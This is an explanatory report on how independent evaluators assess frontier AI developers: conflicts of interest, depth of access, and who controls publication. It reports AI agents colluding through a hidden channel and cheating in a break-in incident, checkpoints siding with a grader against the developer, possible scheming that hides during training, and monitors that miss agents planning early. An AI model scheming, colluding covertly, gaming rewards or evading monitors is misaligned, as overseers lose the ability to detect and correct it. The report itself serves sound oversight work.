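Removing everyone with shares in a developer or a recent job at one could still leave a group of people who think alike. Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva raised this concern in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. (The Center is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.) Kalkar and colleagues quote them as seeing "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often belong to the same networks and hold similar views about AI's risks. This could create an intellectual "monoculture" that weakens scrutiny.

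Some critics within the AI safety community go further and say that evaluators are not independent at all. They argue that people who share a culture worry about the same failures and test for the same things. They add that evaluators want to look reasonable to their friends at the companies and may want to work there one day.

Evaluators who think alike are more likely to miss the same flaws. If three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2³). If they share the same blind spot, that chance could be as high as 20%. Hiring more evaluators from the same circle would then add little protection, even if all of them are honest.

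Defenders of evaluators reply that overlap is inevitable in a small field, and that financial regulators also hire people from the industry they oversee. They add that critics should judge evaluators by what they do, since friends and even housemates often disagree about AI. Critics answer that much of evaluators' work is confidential, so outsiders must rely partly on the ties they can see.

A friendship is weak evidence of whether a particular report is accurate, and it is unfair to treat it as proof of misconduct. But a pattern of ties across the whole field is a reason to expect shared blind spots, whatever the merits of each person.

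The critics disagree about what the blind spot is. Kalkar and colleagues think the current approach focuses too much on catastrophes and neglects everyday harms, such as a faulty system that screens job applicants. Critics within the AI safety community complain that evaluators say too little about the risk of human extinction, for fear of upsetting companies. Both criticisms could be true if evaluators mostly test for catastrophes but are cautious in public.

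Selling shares or waiting out a cooling-off period wouldn't change an evaluator's views, so the best remedy for shared views is probably a mixed team. Kalkar and colleagues cite a proposal for red teams that include accessibility experts and disabled people, who may notice failures that a computer scientist would not think to look for. They accept that evaluators have opinions, but expect them to keep those opinions from deciding the result in advance. It also helps if evaluators write down their questions and methods before testing begins. One member with a different background on a team of five could easily become a token, so that person should be able to choose some of the tests and put any disagreement on record.

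### Bias against developers

Ties to a competitor can make an evaluator too harsh. AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator but, as Bak-Coleman notes, does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. It does require disclosure of a competitor's shareholding.

The issue has already come up with Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

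When American heart specialists write medical guidelines, their rules let a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations. Similarly, a consultant to a rival developer could explain how hackers might attack a model, but not vote on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer under assessment might still object to showing its secrets to someone who works for a competitor.

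Campaigners have a different kind of interest, because someone who has demanded a ban on a certain kind of model would find it embarrassing to report that one of them is safe. The accountants' list covers only public statements in favour of the company, although their general objectivity test could apply to hostile ones too. Most experts have views on whether advanced AI is dangerous, so an evaluator who has written that it could be should be able to disclose this and carry on, but one who has already announced that the model under review is unsafe should leave the verdict to someone else.

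### Expertise against distance

With enough access, outsiders could learn some of what developers' staff know, such as how to get a model to show its full abilities. Other knowledge comes only from working at a particular company. A former employee may know that one of the company's monitoring systems often fails, and where to look for the evidence. She may also be the most reluctant to embarrass the former colleagues who run it.

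The number of experts excluded by a rule on past employment depends heavily on how broad the rule is. Suppose 30 people can run a difficult test, and 18 of them have worked for one of three developers in the past two years, six at each. A rule that bars people only from evaluating a developer they worked for in that period would leave 24 eligible evaluators for each developer. Only 12 would be eligible if the rule excluded anyone who had recently worked for any developer. The narrower rule seems better while experts are scarce, provided that evaluators disclose recent work for competitors.

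In the longer run, people need a way to gain and prove these skills without working for a developer. Kalkar and colleagues propose testing evaluators' proficiency, as forensic laboratories do. Some tests could be hidden among routine cases, so that evaluators wouldn't know which cases were tests. A newcomer who did well would have evidence of competence that didn't depend on a job at OpenAI or Anthropic.

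### Who could serve on a team of five?

An invented team is preparing to assess whether a developer's new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

- Ana, the leader, left the developer eight months ago and can't yet sell her shares in it.
- Ben, a biologist, has no shares, but his wife owns some that she could sell.
- Chloe, who specialises in testing models, is in talks with the developer about a job.
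- David, a security expert, has a consulting contract with a competitor.
- Emma, a virologist, has no ties to any developer and has never tested an AI model. She once signed a petition to ban models this powerful.

The table shows how four sets of rules would apply to them, including the EU panel's rules, which would not normally cover such a team. Where the rules leave room for judgement, the table gives the likely result.

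| | AVERI's proposal | AEF-1 | EU scientific panel | Accountants' provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Can't lead, but could do a narrow technical task | Out, because of her shares | Declares her shares and old job | Probably out, since she can't sell |
| Ben | Stays and discloses | Out unless his wife sells | Declares his wife's shares | Stays if his wife sells enough |
| Chloe | Stays, but must wait before taking the job | Passes the employment question | Declares the talks, and is out if she signs a contract | Probably out unless she ends the talks |
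| David | Stays and discloses | Stays and discloses | Out, because of his contract | May have to give up part of the work |
| Emma | Stays as a specialist | Stays | Stays, but may have to declare the petition | Stays if her virology experience is enough |

AVERI's proposal lets everyone stay on the team but requires a new leader. AEF-1 excludes Ana and Ben, while the EU panel's rules exclude only David. Following the strictest rule for each person would leave only Emma, who doesn't know how to test a model.

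But three of the ties could end within weeks. Ben's wife could sell her shares, Chloe could break off the job talks and David could give up his contract. Chloe would also have to agree not to join the developer for some time after the report came out, because otherwise she could resume the talks immediately. David would still need to disclose his recent work for the competitor. The team would then lose only Ana, and Chloe or David could lead it. This team would lose much less expertise under strict rules if its members learned about them a month or two before the work began.

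## Who decides what evaluators may examine

Evaluators with no financial or personal ties to a developer can still reach a misleading conclusion if the developer decides what they may examine. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs, and the evaluators have time for 500 runs. The chance that they see nothing dangerous is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. They would need about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. A developer that allows only a few days of testing, or limits how fast evaluators can send requests, will therefore probably get a reassuring report even if it puts no pressure on the evaluators.

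The developer can also choose which question the evaluators answer. Evaluators who agree to test a developer's monitoring software might do it thoroughly and never learn that staff ignore half the alarms. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers are busy before a release and tend to hand over whatever is easiest.

### What each kind of access can support

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into the model itself, information about it, and time. They describe three depths of access to the model:

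- Black-box access lets evaluators send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data.
- White-box access opens up all the model's internal calculations and lets evaluators change them.

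Black-box access can still give evaluators much more than the public gets. The developer may supply a version of the model that it never trained to refuse requests, with the safety filters switched off. If the public version won't answer a question about a virus, evaluators can't easily tell whether it lacks the information or is refusing to give it, and a version without refusals helps them find out.

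Grey-box access helps evaluators assess rare behaviour like the one-in-1,000 case. If they can read the model's probabilities, they can estimate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors access to staff interviews and to records of how the company makes decisions. The table shows what evaluators could reasonably conclude from each kind of access.

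| Access | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether the product gave harmful help in the tests | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Unreleased model without refusals or filters | A rough estimate of what the model can do | Abilities that the evaluators' prompts failed to bring out |
| Model internals | A firmer upper limit on its abilities, and signs of hidden behaviour | How the developer will use and monitor the model |
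| Training records | Whether training rewarded a bad behaviour, and when it appeared | Whether the records are complete |
| Internal documents and test results | Whether public claims match the developer's own results | Whether staff follow the documents |
| Staff interviews | Where practice differs from written policy | What people don't know or won't mention |

A developer may give evaluators detailed information or only answer yes or no. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once gave METR only a yes-or-no assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could not verify this. With the full internal reports and transcripts, evaluators could check whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test.

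Time limits what evaluators can do with the access they have. With one to three weeks, they can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Longer access also has drawbacks. The developer has to supervise the work, the release may be delayed, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets.

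Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access and amount of information into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the result. They believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access that the EU Code of Practice mentions but doesn't spell out. One drawback is that someone, at present usually the developer, has to judge how capable the new model is before the evaluators have tested it.

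### Why training records matter

Most outside tests examine the finished model. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that such tests could miss scheming. A tendency to work against the developer might appear partway through training, and later training might then remove the visible signs but leave the tendency in place.

Apollo proposed three tiers of access to a training run. In the first, evaluators test checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. In the second, they also see the training data, the rewards and what the model did in its exercises. In the third, they review what the developer's staff noticed at each stage and what they changed in response. Each correction might be sensible by itself, but a developer that repeatedly trains away suspicious-looking reasoning could end up with a model whose reasoning only looks more innocent.

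Apollo has tried the first tier on a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87% of the time. Someone who tested only the late checkpoint would have seen the problem but not that it had grown during training. The result doesn't confirm Apollo's larger worry, because the behaviour became more visible as training went on.

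These reviews could run alongside training, so they would not delay a release as a last-minute test can. But they would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

An evaluator with a lot of access may still rely on the developer to show it the right things. AVERI's four AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues set out in January 2026, rate an audit by how sure people can be of its conclusions.

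| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company says. The auditor can speak mainly about a particular system | Yes, as the best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says. The auditor sees more confidential material and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, but the auditor can't yet rule out serious deception by the company | No |
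| AAL-4 | Very little. The auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter | No |

Suppose a developer says its staff review every serious alarm about its AI agents. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the alarm system and read the developer's summary of past alarms. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the reviewers and compare the summary with the original records. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out a second, undisclosed set of records.

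The authors recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general, though they consider the right level for each purpose a complex question. AAL-4 may seem excessive, since few people think developers keep secret records. The higher levels would matter more if a government relied on an audit to decide whether a company could keep training a very dangerous model, because the company would then have much more to gain from hiding something.

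Some evaluators already look at whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The review had the breadth of AAL-2, though METR still depended on the developers for much of its information.

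Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which could happen within days or weeks.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Ten days after Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI named four areas it wanted them to test and seven principles it wanted them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents these agreements as pilots.

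According to ITPro, OpenAI offered the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed. These may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documents and conversations with staff, and each assessor gets a different selection.

| Assessor | Main question | Planned work | Materials | Left out or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
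| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards notice? | Six people for four months, in two stages | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | One assessment, then a broader one of monitoring if both sides agree | Checkpoints, records of the model's training exercises and tests, monitoring records | Other training runs |
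| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December, then about eight weeks in early 2027 | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | How test results affect release decisions, until 2027 |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | The access is described only in general terms |

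Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training or controls that constrain it or its successors. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the pilot builds on earlier joint research, in which Apollo tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. Apollo therefore knows the subject well, but may have to judge methods it helped study.

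Apollo can examine relevant code and datasets, and the rewards the model received in training. OpenAI can withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

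METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, including searches for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, but only for one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. thezvi notes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

Transluce will examine tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on the task. Transluce's staff can run some of their own tests and read the raw reasoning of the models they are given, including at least one that is for internal use only. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

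Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff fix unwanted behaviour, so outsiders shouldn't expect it to assess OpenAI's safety.

### How close this comes to an employee's access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with something embarrassing to report would probably keep quiet.

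According to thezvi, three former OpenAI safety researchers also thought the terms would make it easy for the company to hide things. After Altman's promise, one of them, Mikita Balesni, watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" thezvi's main complaint is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic had named such checks as a job for its own embedded evaluators.

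OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company told NPR in a statement that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and to those most relevant to the safety claims under review.

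There are reasons to start small. Anthropic has given METR employee-level access, but in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that this would be enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of material. A team that small has to narrow its work whatever access it gets, and a precise question about one training run may get a better answer than a vague one about the whole company.

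METR can look around Anthropic and then decide for itself what deserves attention, whereas at OpenAI, the company and METR settled on one training run before METR could see what was in the others. If the worst behaviour occurred in another run, METR could miss it even if its work was excellent.

By early December the scope of Apollo's pilot was in dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo considered this too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. One of Apollo's four claims is that no model had attempted subversion during internal use, and evidence about part of one model's training could hardly establish that. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

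### The question the Hugging Face inquiry left out

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how a narrow scope can leave important questions unexamined. OpenAI and the three outside researchers agreed on the scope on 29 July. According to MINT Research, the agreement excluded "How this behavior arose during training and how it could be addressed."

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they found themselves, according to *sept 2026 update* (2026) by the campaign group Not For Private Gain. To read everything in their six days on site, each of the three researchers would have had to get through almost 3,900 items a day. Instead, they reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, with a lot of help from AI.

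Their report was therefore about what the agents did and how they reasoned and worked together. OpenAI's own account, published the same day, 26 August, did discuss training. According to MINT Research, OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common in one of the training runs behind the model responsible, and wrote that "This behavior was subsequently reinforced".

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this serious admission. But outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of how much cheating there was, when staff could have noticed it and whether they have fixed the cause. These questions matter more for preventing another incident than most of what the agents wrote to each other. Michael Chen, an AI science adviser to California's emergency services office, called for a "third-party deep dive" into them.

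The exclusion may have been reasonable. The researchers had only a few days, which was probably too little time to cover both the incident and the training run well, and OpenAI was conducting its own investigation. A second inquiry could have followed. METR's November agreement covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Work under that agreement could help answer some of the same questions if the run used similar methods.

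### Secrets worth protecting

Developers have sound reasons to limit access. An evaluator could misuse a version of a model without refusals, or someone could steal it from them. Leaked details of a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal something about its size and design. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how between them. Developers also need staff to supervise evaluators, and the best-qualified people are often busy with the next model.

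Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. Evaluators can work through an interface that lets them study a model without copying it, or on the developer's premises. Their accounts can expire automatically and give them only the information they need. One employee can be their contact, which saves other staff time.

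OpenAI tried some of these precautions between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

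Two people found all this in three weeks, under tight security, in a system that OpenAI's own staff had built and checked. This is good evidence that deep access is worth the trouble and that a developer can provide it without giving up control of its secrets. It is less reassuring about longer arrangements, because an escort can stop someone from copying a file but not from remembering an idea. Soni and Mehraj report that companies fear embedded staff will take proprietary information to their rivals.

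Security can be a legitimate reason to withhold a document, but it can also be a convenient excuse. When OpenAI refuses Apollo a document on security grounds, Apollo can't judge whether the reason is genuine, because it hasn't seen the document. Transluce's right of appeal to a board committee is better than leaving the decision to the managers whose work is under review, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

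Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Those members could tell their colleagues whether the material affected the conclusions without revealing its contents. Regulators could also have one of their own staff look at anything a developer withholds, which would give developers less reason to invent security concerns.

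### A test that kept both sides' secrets

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because scores mean little once a developer has trained its model on them. But an evaluator that tests a model through the developer's interface has to send the questions to the developer's computers. It could avoid this by running the model itself, but it would need the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and developers almost never share them.

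In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google tried a "double-blind" evaluation that was meant to protect both. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware encrypts the data being processed so that even the machine's owner can't read it. MINT Research describes how it worked:

1. Each side approved the code that the enclave would run. Google wanted to keep some of its code secret, so special software checked that the hidden parts used only permitted functions and had no way to send the questions out.
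2. The hardware produced an "attestation", a signed record of which code was running, to show that nobody had swapped in something else.
3. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted weights went into the enclave, where the model answered the questions.
4. AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that had been on sale for a year. The questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute did a second evaluation with private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

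Google did not see the questions and AVERI did not see the weights, but AVERI could not verify everything. It knowingly accepted that some of Google's code would go uninspected, because adapting the whole model to the scheme was too much work. Outsiders also can't rebuild Google's operating system for the enclave from scratch to confirm that it matches the published version, and Google's own services sign and check the attestation. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, although cheating would have been harder than in an ordinary test.

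AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published no safety score, so the public learned that the method had worked but not whether Gemini was safe. This was reasonable for a trial of the technology. Encryption slows the computer by less than 5%, according to earlier work the partners cite. Legal agreements and code review took most of the effort, and both should take less if evaluators and developers can reuse the same contracts and code.

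The model fitted on a single chip, and the next step is to do the same with groups of chips, which larger models need. Even then, the method would protect only the secrecy of a test. Evaluators would still have to agree with the developer on which model to examine and when. They also couldn't tell from the answers alone how the model was trained or how staff responded to warnings.

### Who chooses the risks

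All four of OpenAI's agreements concern whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work. None covers whether ChatGPT makes lonely people lonelier or whether employers who use it reject good applicants. OpenAI largely chose these subjects itself, though it had reason to start with model behavior and safeguards after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Kalkar and colleagues, who think independent assessment concentrates too much on catastrophes, argue that tests of a model can't settle questions about its everyday use. A hospital may connect a safe model to the wrong records, or give its advice to staff who are too busy to check it. They would therefore limit each finding to a particular version, purpose and group of users. If an evaluator approved a model for drafting emails at a bank, nobody could cite that approval to justify using the same model to decide who gets a loan.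 Companies that use AI in these ways rarely get the information they need from developers to test it properly.

The case for putting catastrophes first is that some would be irreversible, and there are few evaluators. Dangerous abilities also need attention before release, when only people with the developer's permission can test for them. Researchers can study a chatbot's effects on its users once it is on sale, and courts and regulators already deal with discrimination and faulty products.

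But those regulators often miss harm that nobody notices, as New York's trouble with hiring software showed. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents thought independent verification was most useful where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was inadequate. Catastrophic risks meet the first condition, and hiring software may well meet the second.

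AVERI's framework covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. A single auditor would struggle to cover all of these, and Brundage and colleagues expect individual audits to specialise. Someone then has to make sure that the audits together leave no important gap, and a developer has little incentive to do so.

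Kalkar and colleagues want legislators to set criteria that include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does by itself, and whether people can challenge its decisions. Putting these criteria in law would stop developers from avoiding awkward subjects and evaluators from examining only the subjects they prefer. But a list of risks in a law can be years old by the time an evaluator uses it. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum scope and leave evaluators some time to follow up on what they find. In a 20-day assessment, for example, they might have four days for questions that neither legislators nor the developer had anticipated.

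## Who decides what evaluators may publish

An evaluator who finds a serious problem may need permission to tell the public about it, because deep access usually comes with a confidentiality agreement. Some of these agreements let the developer block a report entirely, while others let it remove only a few kinds of detail.

### Five degrees of control

Suppose an evaluator working inside an AI developer stages 200 attempts by AI agents to copy confidential files, and the developer's monitoring system misses 80 of them, or 40%. The system reads only the last page of each agent's reasoning, so it misses agents that make their plans earlier. The developer has publicly called its monitoring reliable. How much the public learns about the finding depends on the evaluator's contract with the developer.

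| The developer's power | What it does with the finding | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole text | Withholds consent until the evaluator rewrites the report or gives up | That an outsider reviewed the monitoring, or nothing |
| Approval of confidential facts | Refuses to release the 40% figure or its cause, since both come from internal tests | That the monitoring has "significant weaknesses" |
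| Redaction within fixed categories | Removes the cause, because the categories include details that would help an attacker | That the monitoring missed 40% of staged attempts |
| Comment only | Objects that the tests were unrealistic, and the evaluator prints the objection | The 40%, the cause and the developer's reply |
| No prior review | Nothing, because it sees the report when everyone else does | The 40% and the cause |

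Fixed categories help only if they are narrow. A category such as "commercially sensitive information" could also cover the 40% figure, since a customer might cancel a contract after reading it.

Publishing without prior review may not be best for the public. Attackers would learn how to get past the monitoring before the developer could fix it. The developer would also have no chance to tell the evaluator that, say, 30 of the 80 missed attempts had set off an alarm in another system.

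Evaluators should also be able to mention redactions, because readers who know that the developer removed the cause from the report can at least ask about it. Without a deadline, a developer that has only a right to comment could spend four months on its comments and release the model in the meantime.

### METR's pilot with four developers

METR has given an unusually frank account of working under such terms. In February and March 2026, it assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four.

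METR explains that no company had the right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. In the table's terms, the companies had approval over confidential facts but not over the whole text.

But a company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers could not have known if a fifth had joined and left. Silent exits can make a report misleading even if every sentence in it is true. If eight developers join a pilot and the two with the worst problems leave, the evaluator can truthfully write that it found no serious problem at any participant. The right to leave may affect the report even if no company uses it, since an evaluator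 who objects too strongly to one redaction could lose all of that company's evidence.

METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. It also says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, which is why it offered the silent exit and was slower to resist redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

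METR's case is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on developers without being paid by them. METR doesn't seem to need developers' money, since CNBC (2026) reports that in August METR announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months.

METR stands by its conclusions, including the unflattering main finding that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. Leaving out claims that an author can't defend is also ordinary good practice. But it is unclear whether METR was equally strict with favourable claims. If an evaluator drops weak criticism and keeps equally weak praise, its report will be too favourable even if it contains no errors, and readers can't check for this because they don't see what was left out. METR accepts that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability"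 and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

The report on the Hugging Face break-in involved similar compromises. According to Reuters, OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood Research changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. The two nonprofits stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting and redaction. This worry is more public-spirited than the fear of losing a client, since a harsh report might deprive the public of the next investigation, but it can soften a report in the same way.

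### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

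The companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about past dealings, said that the information a developer most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. The cause of the missed attempts in the invented example is this sort of information.

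Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

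These replies contradict the anonymous sources less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text, but it may not need that. Reuters saw a contract that bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and developers already use contracts of this kind with some evaluators. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so such a clause lets a developer decide most of what a report contains.

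Evaluators can limit how many of their staff know a developer's secrets. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". This may ease a developer's fear of careless leaks, but it doesn't protect the developer from what METR deliberately publishes, which was the main subject of the talks.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The main terms, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes at length from the announcement, are these:

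- Access. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.
- Exclusions. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits. Clubic adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture after an internal review if a question really calls for it.
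- Publication. METR can publish its own assessments of risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto.
- Redaction. Anthropic can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories set in advance.
- Objection. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contained.
- Separation. The team works under enforceable agreements, and the rest of METR's staff can't see its work, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

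METR said its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access.

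These terms are much better than the ones METR had in the spring. The right to object is especially useful because Anthropic risks public criticism if it makes an unjustified redaction. But Anthropic can "require" redactions, which suggests that it also decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories. If METR disagrees, readers have to choose whom to believe without seeing the passage.

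METR is also the only evaluator with this combination of rights. Anthropic has three tiers for evaluators. In the lowest, they conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. In the top tier, they also get access similar to an employee's.

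SecureBio is in the lowest tier for its review of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. According to CNA, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights after the review. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own rule that developers have no authority to remove unfavourable findings, although Anthropic may well approve everything SecureBio writes. Anthropic itself lists freedom to publish as one of four things evaluators need, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access.

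Anthropic starts small because it wants to see whether a new evaluator can keep secrets and has the skills and resources for the work. This is a reasonable argument for limiting access, since a leak can't be undone. It is a less convincing argument for requiring approval of the report's text, because Anthropic could protect its secrets with the same narrow redactions it uses for METR. An evaluator hoping to move up a tier also has a reason to make its first report favorable to Anthropic.

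### When the conclusion survives but the evidence doesn't

On 5 November, METR published a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this work began well before the embedded programme, and the terms gave the company more freedom. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material.

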